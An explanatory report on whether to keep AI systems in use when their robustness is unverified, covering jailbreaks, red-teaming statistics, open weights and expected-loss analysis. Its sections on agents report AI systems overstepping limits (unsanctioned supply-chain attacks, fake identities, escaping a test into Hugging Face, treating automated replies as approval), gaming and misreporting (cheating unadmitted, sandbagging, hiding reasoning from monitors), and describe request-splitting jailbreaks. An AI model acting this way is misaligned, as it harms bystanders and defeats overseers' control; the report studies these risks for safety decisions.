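# Deciding whether to keep AI systems in use when their robustness is unverified

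## What is being decided when an AI system's robustness is unverified?

General-purpose AI systems learn patterns from very large collections of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, drafting text, writing software and operating a computer. Almost a billion people use them in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Developers test these systems first, but they cannot try everything users will type or every setting in which customers will use a system. Some faults are therefore found only after deployment, when a system has been made available to the public, to selected customers or within an organisation. Somebody then has to decide whether to keep it in use. In June 2026, for example, the US developer Anthropic switched off its model Claude Fable 5 for all customers three days after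 release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government ordered this, and that the company believed the order was based on a reported way around the model's safeguards.

### What robustness is, and how it fails

Robustness is the extent to which a system, together with its safeguards, keeps behaving as intended under attack or in conditions unlike those it was tested in. The definition includes safeguards because two products built on the same model can differ in robustness. Anthropic, for example, released one model as both Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, and the two are not equally robust.

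Most public attention goes to jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a chatbot might refuse to tell a teenager how to get into a neighbour's wireless network, then give the answer when the teenager splits the request into five innocent-looking questions. Simple tricks like splitting up a request or rephrasing it still work some of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one or a few prohibited behaviours, from universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of them. An attacker with only a narrow jailbreak has to find another trick for the next task. In another kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page or document that the system will process.

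A system can also fail without an attacker when conditions differ from those of the tests. For example, a pharmacy might test an assistant in English and find its advice on doses sound, but the assistant might then give the wrong dose to a customer who writes in a language that was rare in the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems perform worse in such languages and also struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems.

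AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, can exceed their instructions. For example, an agent told to free disk space by deleting duplicate photographs might run out of duplicates and go on to delete the holiday videos. This can happen on an ordinary computer without any attack. Because an agent acts by itself, the damage may be complete before a person can step in. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to incidents with AI models already in use, describes a much more serious invented scenario in which a model working on an antiviral drug hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power.

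A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another. A filter that recognises dangerous requests will not correct a wrong dose or stop an agent that causes harm while carrying out harmless instructions. A common precaution for agents is sandboxing, which limits what the agent can do, for instance by barring it from posting to the internet or editing files.

### Safeguards and red-teaming

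Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, but they seldom rely on that training alone. Many add a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that detects and blocks harmful requests or outputs. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones (false positives). Changing the threshold for blocking reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. Users experience this as refusals of reasonable requests.

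Layered safeguards, also known as defence in depth, combine imperfect protections: the model's training, classifiers, and later analysis of usage for signs of misuse. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and they miss independently, only one attack in a thousand passes all three. But the misses are probably not independent, since wording that disguises a request from one layer may well disguise it from the next. Attackers can also try again. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only about 7% per attempt would produce that result, so a low success rate on a single attempt can be a poor guide to what a patient attacker will achieve.

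Much of the evidence about safeguards comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. Anthropic says that its staff, private organisations, the US government and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. This is evidence of robustness, but other testers, or the same ones with more time, might still find one.

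### Unverified does not mean unsafe

An AI system's robustness is unverified when the available evidence does not support the confidence that its use requires. The same test record might be ample for a system that drafts party invitations but far too thin for one that advises on medicines. A developer can therefore address a shortfall in evidence either by gathering more or by giving the system less demanding work.

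To show that a system is unsafe, somebody has to produce a failure that leads to more harm than is tolerable for the system's use. A jailbreak that yields only what any search engine would supply shows that a safeguard failed, but not by itself that the system is dangerous.

Most decisions about deployed systems concern unverified robustness, because no number of failed attacks can prove that a system has no weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible for any provider. The company has an interest in not being held to that standard, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is consistent with this view. It finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate, although developers have made progress against them. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness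 or risk afterwards.

The decision is how much uncertainty to accept, for which use, and under what restrictions until robustness is verified. Withdrawing every system with unverified robustness would leave very few in use, but if systems stayed in use until somebody proved them unsafe, the proof would sometimes come only when they caused harm. In a typical case, several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. The developers released the models with additional safeguards.

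### The options

Ordinary risk management treats this decision as a loop. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loop works for AI. The developer assesses the risk and compares it with criteria set in advance. If the risk is too high, the developer adds protections and assesses it again, until the risk becomes acceptable or the developer halts deployment or recalls the model. There are several options between leaving a system alone and removing it. The table lists the steps from mildest to most severe, with the speeds expected when the provider runs the model on computers it controls.

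| Option | What the provider does | How fast, and whether it can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | Accepts the risk as it stands | The provider can change course at any time |
| Continue with monitoring | Watches requests and outputs for misuse and closes offending accounts | Quick to start if the tools exist; easy to stop |
| Patch | Retrains a classifier or the model to block the reported failure | Often days or weeks to build and test; the provider can restore the earlier version |
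| Narrow the features | Turns off web browsing or autonomous action, shortens the text that the model can process, or caps the number of requests | Quick in both directions where these are settings |
| Limit access to vetted users | Cuts off everyone except approved customers | Quick to impose; readmitting people takes as long as the vetting |
| Fall back to an older model | Sends requests to a predecessor | Quick if the predecessor is still running |
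| Withdraw | Removes the system from use, by choice or under compulsion | Possible within hours; return waits on repair and review, and deleting the model is final |

The order is only rough, because a customer who fails the vetting loses more than one who has to use an older model. Providers can also combine the steps, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend, for instance by keeping emergency services connected while limiting everyone else. A fallback can cover part of the traffic. For example, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, it goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

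Keeping a system running unchanged is the easiest decision to revise, but the harm that results may be the hardest to undo. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who obtains the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model. The provider can quickly close the account, but it can't recall the design if the user has already circulated it. Harm can also accumulate quickly. In 2012, a fault in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm $440 million in under an hour, leaving little time for staff to decide on a response. Automatic triggers can act faster, but they also fire on false alarms, which disrupt users and, if frequent, lead staff to stop treating alarms as urgent. O'Brien and colleagues propose a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown.

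### Why published weights cannot be withdrawn

The options in the table work only if someone controls access to the model. With a hosted model, customers send requests over the internet to computers that the developer or a partner runs, so a change on those computers reaches every customer. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot switch off those copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are published. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself, which makes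 the admission somewhat more credible.

Once a model's weights have been released, only partial remedies exist. Websites that host the model can take copies down, which deters casual users but not someone who has kept a copy. Cloud companies could cut off operators who rent their machines, but not a person who runs the model at home. The developer can issue a corrected version, but it helps only those who install it. The safeguards are also weaker, because a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. One skilled team can do this and publish the result for people with no skill. A single government's order would not reach every copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of these models as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders irreversibly once the weights are out.

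Developers have to decide whether to go ahead with an open-weight model before they release it, because they can't recall the weights afterward. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds for these models than for hosted ones, and release in stages. They cite GLM-5.3, which Z.AI offered first to vetted security partners and then to a wider public as a hosted service, publishing the weights only after safety evaluations. Irreversible release also benefits honest users. A hospital that runs a published model on its own machines keeps its data there, and no outside company can suddenly switch the model off.

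### Who takes part, and what they stand to lose

The developer usually decides whether to keep a system running. If it stops the system, it loses revenue and some customers to competitors, and it may break contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime. If the system stays in use and causes harm, the developer faces blame and possibly legal claims. A cautious developer also worries that a less careful competitor will keep selling a product with the same weakness.

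Business customers have built their own products on the model, and those products may stop working if the model is withdrawn. If it stays in use and fails, the public encounters the failure in a product with the customer's name on it. A government that buys AI faces much the same risks, except that the product may be a public service or a military capability, and a replacement may take longer to procure. The same government is also a regulator, and the two roles can conflict. As a regulator, it faces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": it can act early and entrench a measure that does not work, or wait for conclusive evidence and leave people exposed to harm.

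Outside testers include UK AISI, its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), private firms and independent researchers. A tester loses credibility if it clears a system that later fails, or if it raises alarms over trivial findings. Testers also often depend on the developer for access, which they may put at risk by being blunt. The same company can both test a system and sell access to it. Amazon's researchers reported the technique that preceded the Fable 5 order, and Amazon's cloud business offers Fable 5 to its customers.

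The people with the most at stake are not on this list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three anonymous rounds, in which participants saw one another's reasoning and could revise their ratings. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and general-purpose developers and governance bodies the most responsible for addressing them. They gave the highest severity rating, 3.49 out of 5, to both dangerous capabilities and competition between developers. These ratings summarise opinion, as Saeri and colleagues caution, and do not measure how often harm occurs. It is still plausible that the people who make the decisions do not bear most of the damage from bad ones.

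### Why stopping differs from not starting

Withdrawing a model takes away something people have come to rely on, while holding back an unreleased one disappoints people who were hoping for it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. They expect companies to become less willing to withdraw models as they are built into more products and put to more sensitive uses, where a sudden shutdown could cause serious economic harm or even deaths.

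A company that withdraws a system also admits a fault, or appears to. Outsiders may never hear about a model that a company decided not to release, but a withdrawal is public and customers ask why. Even a company ordered to withdraw a system has reason to dispute any implied fault. Anthropic complied with the June directive but argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product in wide commercial use.

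Whoever decides whether to keep an AI system in use has evidence that nobody had at release, because users have found uses and weaknesses that the testers missed. New tools and methods may also have made the model more capable than it was when its developer assessed it. Even if the decision to release the system was sound, it can therefore become a poor reason to keep using it.

It is harder to decide how much weight to give people's dependence on a system. Ignoring the harm to those who would lose the service would be reckless. Yet if dependence always counts in favour of keeping a system, the systems hardest to remove will be those whose failure would hurt the most people. O'Brien and colleagues propose reducing this conflict in advance, with contracts that allow sudden restrictions and with fallback arrangements for customers whose work is critical to safety. These measures make stopping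 less disruptive, but they cannot guarantee that the substitute works. For example, an application that sends the model very long documents will still break if the fallback accepts only short ones.

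## How much can testing show about robustness?

Thousands of failed attacks on a system are some evidence that it is robust. Statisticians can measure the strength of that evidence if the attacks are independent of one another and resemble what the system will face in use, but attacks on AI systems rarely meet either condition.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of the requests it receives, and that testers draw n of those requests at random. Each request has a chance of 1 − p of going well, so the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

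(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For example, a pharmacy might check 300 of its AI assistant's answers, picked at random from a normal month. If all of them are correct, the pharmacy can be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 100 is wrong. If the error rate were 1% or higher, it would have found at least one mistake in a sample of this size at least 95% of the time.

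An Anthropic study described below involved about 198,000 attempts. If that many trials produced no failures, the bound would be about 1.5 failures in 100,000 requests. A popular service may handle 100 million requests, and at that rate about 1,500 of them would fail. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the trials could not rule out 1,500. To bring the bound down to one failure in 100 million requests, testers would need 300 million trials without a failure.

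The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. If the people or programs grading the answers catch only half the mistakes, the bound doubles to 6/n. It also assumes that the system stays the same. After a developer retrains the model or adjusts a classifier, the old trials apply to a system that is no longer in use.

### Why the bound does not hold against attackers

Attackers search for requests that work instead of sending them at random. Suppose a system fails on just one of a million possible requests. A test of 10,000 random requests has a 99% chance of finding no failures, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of three failures in 10,000. But an attacker needs to find only that one request, and can then reuse it and share it with others.

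A jailbreak can be just as rare and reusable. Its wording may be so odd that no random sample of requests would include it, yet an attacker who finds it may succeed every time. The bound for ordinary requests could be correct and still be useless for predicting how often this attacker will succeed.

Attackers learn something from each refusal about what the safeguard detects, and they adjust their next attempt. Red-teamers do the same, so their attempts are not independent. A campaign of 198,000 attempts might contain only a few hundred different ideas, each tried in hundreds of variations, and nobody knows how many independent attempts it should count as.

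### What red-teamers have found

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the classifiers that guard Anthropic's models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They gave participants access to a guarded model and eight forbidden questions, and offered up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all eight. An answer counted as a success if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. A jailbreak that succeeded on more than five questions counted as high-risk.

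The final version of the classifiers faced an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. Participants found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to discover, and none that worked on all eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, conclude that nobody found a universal jailbreak. That is true if a universal jailbreak must work on all eight questions, but a footnote in their paper requires only a majority, and the high-risk jailbreak met that definition by working on six or seven.

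The choice also changes the bound. With zero failures, it is 1.5 in 100,000, as given above. One failure raises it to about 2.4 in 100,000, because the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.7.

Hours of effort are probably a better measure than attempts, since safeguards work by using up attackers' time. If every hour of red-teaming were equally productive, 1,736 hours without an all-eight jailbreak would be compatible with a rate of one such jailbreak per 580 hours. Fifteen people working full time would put in 580 hours in about a week.

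A clean result depends partly on who did the testing, because in practice some testers achieve far more per hour than others. Participants in the bounty programme had also failed to find an all-eight jailbreak for the version before the final one, but Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort.

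UK AISI's experts needed much less time with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In six hours, they developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Citing OpenAI's system card, the developer's report on its safety tests, the security vendor Penligent writes that UK AISI later found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6.

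Claude Fable 5 had a better record at its release, since red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak. Its classifiers also worked well when nobody was trying to get around them. They divert cyber requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, and Anthropic reports in the system card that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The underlying model scores far higher when tested without those safeguards. Neither finding ruled out narrow jailbreaks, and within days Amazon's researchers reported a technique that Anthropic considers narrow.

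Results like these are hard to extrapolate, because a safeguard that held against last year's attackers may not hold against this year's. UK AISI reported in February that attack methods improved in 2026. Safeguards can also fail for mundane reasons. In their own tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks. Even an excellent classifier can't block a request that a configuration error has routed around it.

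### Why proof is not available instead

In formal verification, a person or a program proves that a system has a stated property for every input in a defined set, including inputs that no tester would think of, rather than checking a sample. Engineers have verified small operating-system kernels and small neural networks with narrow tasks this way, but they cannot yet verify the safety of a large language model.

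Size is one obstacle to proving that a network is robust. In a common type of network, each artificial neuron is either on or off for a given input, and a proof has to cover every combination that can occur. A network of 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verification programs can handle networks of this size by ruling out many combinations at once. A large language model can have millions of neurons, along with other components that are harder to analyse.

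It is also unclear what anyone should prove. For a system that warns pilots of collisions, engineers can write the requirement as a formula: if another aircraft is within a certain distance and closing at a certain speed, the system must advise a turn. Nobody has a formula for "gives no real help to someone building a weapon", because whether a paragraph helps depends on its meaning and on what the reader already knows. Researchers could try to prove something narrower, such as that a classifier's output for a given sentence stays the same when one word changes to a synonym, but that proof wouldn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole sentence.

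Proof is more promising for the ordinary software around a model. "This agent cannot open a connection to the internet" is a precise statement, and engineers can try to prove that a sandbox enforces it. Such a proof holds only if the real equipment matches the description used in the proof. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a UK AISI test, published on 1 December 2026, in which an unintended router misconfiguration let AI models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

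### Systems that exceed their instructions

An agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. To look for this, testers have to give the agent a legitimate task and watch what it does. UK AISI reports that in July 2026 it discovered that agents in one of its own exercises had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. The exercise compared seven models on two simulated computer networks over 122 runs.

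In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on people who had no part in the test, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). In such an attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, so that they install the code themselves.

UK AISI then built a simulation to find out how common such behaviour is. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in 100 scenarios, running each five times. In each scenario, the model had a difficult hacking exercise with a specified target. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk. The testers switched off Astra's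 cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such attacks, to see what the model itself would do.

Astra completed a supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The even older GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested in fewer scenarios. In some runs, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

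Five runs of one scenario tend to be similar, so 500 runs provide less information than 500 different scenarios would. But even if each scenario counted only once, the gap between Astra and Sol would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The 29.2% itself is harder to interpret. UK AISI wrote the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, and the classifiers would probably have blocked much of it, so customers should expect a much lower rate. But some runs reached their limit before the model had finished, and longer runs might have produced more attacks.

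The testers also tried clearer instructions. To the ten scenarios in which Astra had attacked most often in early testing, they added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clear instructions evidently help a lot, but four attacks despite an explicit rule would still be serious on a real network.

An approval step protects people only if a person answers the request. In the same ten scenarios, Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs, and always received an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

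OpenAI's own results suggest the opposite. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut hidden in the surrounding equipment. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, again without cyber safeguards. OpenAI built this test after its agents escaped from a similar exercise in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

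Both results may be right. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, although it says it did not create training tasks to match this test. Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone without learning to leave strangers' software alone. If so, neither test on its own would show which model is safer to deploy. OpenAI cautions that the zero result does not prove Astra would respect every limit in real use.

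Incidents outside the planned tests have also changed developers' conclusions. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions from very low to low. The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cyber evaluations.

### When a model recognises a test

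An AI model may behave differently in tests than in use if it picks up on signs that its surroundings are artificial. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran, but an AI model may change its behaviour without anyone having designed it to. Running more trials in a setting that the model can identify as a test doesn't solve this problem, because the results are evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

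The error can go in either direction. A model might behave better because it expects somebody to be checking, or worse because it thinks the victims are imaginary. Souly and colleagues think the second effect may explain some of Astra's attacks. Astra correctly spotted errors in some simulations, but in other runs it reasoned that a developer it was dealing with was a real person. Souly and colleagues still consider the behaviour concerning. The July incident partly supports their view, since Mythos 5 made its attempt against real people, although it is a different company's model.

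Testers often look for signs that a model is aware of being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This method may be getting weaker. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without being caught. This is not evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to.

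Cheating creates the opposite problem, because it can make a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning.

One response is to make simulations more convincing. Souly and colleagues let the model running the simulation go back and correct its mistakes when Astra noticed them. Another response is to start from records of real work. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model, and counted roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with Sol. OpenAI treats this result mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because its customers' work differs from its employees'.

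### Comparing versions

Tests are better at ranking systems than at certifying them. If two versions face the same attacks, many of the test's faults affect both equally. Cunningham and colleagues ran red-teaming campaigns against four versions of their classifiers, with these results:

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
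| One classifier that reads answers together with requests | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap screen followed by a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 (experts outside the programme found some) |
| Final version, which also uses the guarded model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The rate of high-risk jailbreaks fell from about 1.9 per 100,000 attempts for the earliest version to 0.5 for the final one, but these rates are based on few jailbreaks. If the final version had been no more robust than the earliest, red-teamers would have found three or four high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The campaigns also differed in their rewards and in half of their questions. The final version is probably more robust than the earliest, but the results cannot show whether it is more robust than the version just before it.

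Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, tested Astra and Sol on the same 1,810 prompt injections, which makes the comparison cleaner. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. The attacks came from competitions in early 2026, before Astra's release, so the attackers had not yet had a chance to adapt to it.

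An outside tester can compare versions only if the developer provides each one. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release. Testers can still find faults after a release, but by then customers are exposed to them.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

Testers can also estimate how much work an attack takes, even when they cannot say whether it will succeed. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. It still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

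The effort needed for a jailbreak also varies within a single model. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers concentrate their defences on the dangers that worry them most. A single robustness score would not have shown this difference.

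An estimate of the hours needed to find a jailbreak is useful to a decision-maker who knows something about the likely attackers. Thirty hours of work would deter a bored teenager but might not deter a criminal group. The estimate also covers only discovery, and if the person who finds the jailbreak publishes it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. A long discovery time therefore gives the provider a chance to notice attackers and respond, which is less useful if nobody is monitoring for attacks.

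What an attacker gains from a jailbreak also matters. UK AISI's December test measured this by having models with their safeguards disabled try to break into a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a cost of $429. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also succeeded every time, in 15.4 hours and for $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had automated protection but no human defenders. Help Net Security reports that an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The result does suggest that jailbreaking the newest model would be worth more to an attacker than jailbreaking Sol.

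### Detecting known failures

Tests are most reliable when testers already know what to look for. Once someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can add it to a fixed collection and run the collection against every new version of the system. This is called regression testing, and it can quickly show whether a fix has worked or whether a later change has undone it. OpenAI keeps such a collection for biological, violent and cyber requests.

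A high score on old attacks is easier to achieve than robustness to new ones, because a developer can train a model on the attacks in the collection. OpenAI guards against this by taking half of the prompts from an automated attacker that it did not use to produce training data. But the collection still consists of attacks that worked on earlier models.

The same limit applies to agents. According to Help Net Security, UK AISI considers information from past incidents valuable for testing new models, but says how to detect entirely new kinds of failure is an urgent, open technical question. It developed its test for supply-chain attacks after models had already tried them on real targets.

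## How can the cost of continuing be weighed against the cost of withdrawing?

Testing can at best give a rough idea of how likely a system is to fail. To choose between leaving the system alone, restricting it and withdrawing it, a decision-maker also needs to estimate the loss from each option if the worry about robustness proves right and if it proves wrong. The usual way to combine these estimates is to calculate each option's expected loss, which is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

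### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A researcher reports a flaw in a deployed AI system, and the developer needs two weeks to build a repair. The flaw is severe with probability p and otherwise harmless. If it is severe and the developer leaves the system unchanged, the public suffers $400 million of harm in those two weeks. Withdrawing the system prevents all the harm but costs $30 million in lost revenue and disruption to customers, whether or not the flaw is severe. Restricting the system, for instance by turning off the affected feature, costs $5 million and prevents 80% of the harm, so $80 million remains if the flaw is severe.

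| Option | Cost if harmless | Cost if severe | Expected loss ($m) | Expected loss at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | $0 | $400m | 400p | $20m |
| Restrict | $5m | $85m | 5 + 80p | $9m |
| Withdraw | $30m | $30m | 30 | $30m |

At p = 5%, leaving the system unchanged has an expected loss of 0.05 × $400 million = $20 million. Restricting it costs $5 million for certain, plus an expected 0.05 × $80 million = $4 million in remaining harm. The total is $9 million, which makes restriction the best option.

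To find where the best option changes, set the expected losses equal to each other. Leaving the system unchanged and restricting it are equally good when

400p = 5 + 80p, so 320p = 5 and p ≈ 1.6%

Restriction and withdrawal are equally good when

5 + 80p = 30, so 80p = 25 and p ≈ 31%

Restriction is therefore the best choice when the chance of a severe flaw is between about 1.6% and 31%. Two managers who put that chance at 3% and 25% should both choose restriction, despite their very different estimates.

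That agreement depends on having a good middle option. If restriction prevented only 20% of the harm, perhaps because attackers could easily work around it, its expected loss at p = 5% would rise to $21 million, slightly worse than doing nothing. Restriction would then be the best option only if p were between about 6% and 8%. With no middle option, the developer should withdraw the system once p exceeds 30/400, or 7.5%.

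### What better evidence is worth

Suppose the developer could find out immediately whether the flaw was severe. It would withdraw the system at a cost of $30 million if the flaw was severe, and otherwise leave it alone at no cost. Since the flaw is severe in 5% of cases, the expected loss would be 0.05 × $30 million = $1.5 million, compared with $9 million for restricting the system without knowing. The difference, $7.5 million, is the value of information, the most the developer should pay to find out.

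Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test misses one in ten severe flaws and wrongly flags one in ten harmless ones. It would correctly flag a severe flaw in 4.5% of cases and wrongly flag a harmless one in 9.5%, so the developer would withdraw the system 14% of the time, at an expected cost of $4.2 million. The test would miss a severe flaw in another 0.5% of cases, which adds $2 million and brings the total to $6.2 million. This test is therefore worth only $2.8 million. A less informative test could be worth nothing. If it could only move the estimated chance of a severe flaw from 5% to 3% or 10%, restriction would remain the best option whatever the result.

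Evidence also takes time to gather. Suppose all the costs in the example build up evenly over the two weeks and the answer arrives after three days. Restricting the system for those three days has an expected cost of about $1.9 million, and acting on the answer for the other 11 days adds about $1.2 million. The total of $3.1 million is well below the $9 million for two weeks of restriction, so it is worth waiting for the answer. But leaving the system unchanged during the wait would cost $4.3 million instead of $1.9 million. People who want to keep a system running often say they are waiting for evidence, but a developer can also restrict the system while waiting.

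### Costs missing from the calculation

A sum of money doesn't show whether people can repair the harm it measures. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, make this distinction. They rate scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system on severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm). Persistence is hard to measure, and they use economic impact as a stand-in for both when they plot 12 scenarios.

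A decision-maker could give permanent harm extra weight. If the $400 million in the example counted double, withdrawal would become the best option at about 16% instead of 31%. The right weight depends on how much people care about keeping the chance to correct a mistake, so it can't be calculated.

The total also doesn't show who bears the losses. Suppose the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the public's harm, through lawsuits and lost business, but all of the cost of restriction. At p = 5%, its expected loss is $2 million if it does nothing and $5.4 million if it restricts the system. The developer would save money by doing nothing, even though the total expected loss would be higher. Some of the people harmed may never have used the system or benefited from it. A government can make the opposite mistake and order a withdrawal when continuing would be better overall, because the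 developer and its customers bear most of the cost of the order.

The hardest number to estimate is p, because a new kind of flaw has no record from which to calculate a probability. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate how likely their scenarios are. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that planning around a forecast works badly under deep uncertainty. Either people cannot agree on the forecast and nothing happens, or they trust it and their plans fail when it proves wrong. Mengesha favours robust decision-making, in which planners test each option against hundreds of plausible futures and look for one that does acceptably well across many of them. In the example, restriction does acceptably well whether p is 3% or 25%, so nobody has to settle which is right.

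Unlike this method, choosing the option with the least costly worst case would mean withdrawing the system whatever the value of p, because withdrawal would cost at most $30 million, compared with $85 million for restriction and $400 million for doing nothing. Anyone could then shut down a service by submitting an alarming report, however flimsy.

### When other models have the same weakness

Developers often defend a system by pointing out that other models can already do the same thing. In the dispute over Fable 5's withdrawal, for example, Anthropic compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a system adds beyond what other available tools already make possible.

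The argument can change which decision is right. Suppose that attackers who lost access to the system in the example could do three-quarters of the damage with other models. Withdrawal would then prevent only $100 million of the $400 million in damage. If we count only the harm that the developer can prevent, the expected loss at p = 5% is $5 million for leaving the system unchanged and $6 million for restricting it, so leaving it unchanged becomes slightly better.

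For this to be true, the other models must be about as capable, as easy to obtain and as poorly protected. A similar product name or a similar score on a general test isn't enough. For an attacker trying to break into UK AISI's simulated company network, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a poor substitute for GPT-6 Astra. The alternatives must also remain available, since a rival may repair its model next week.

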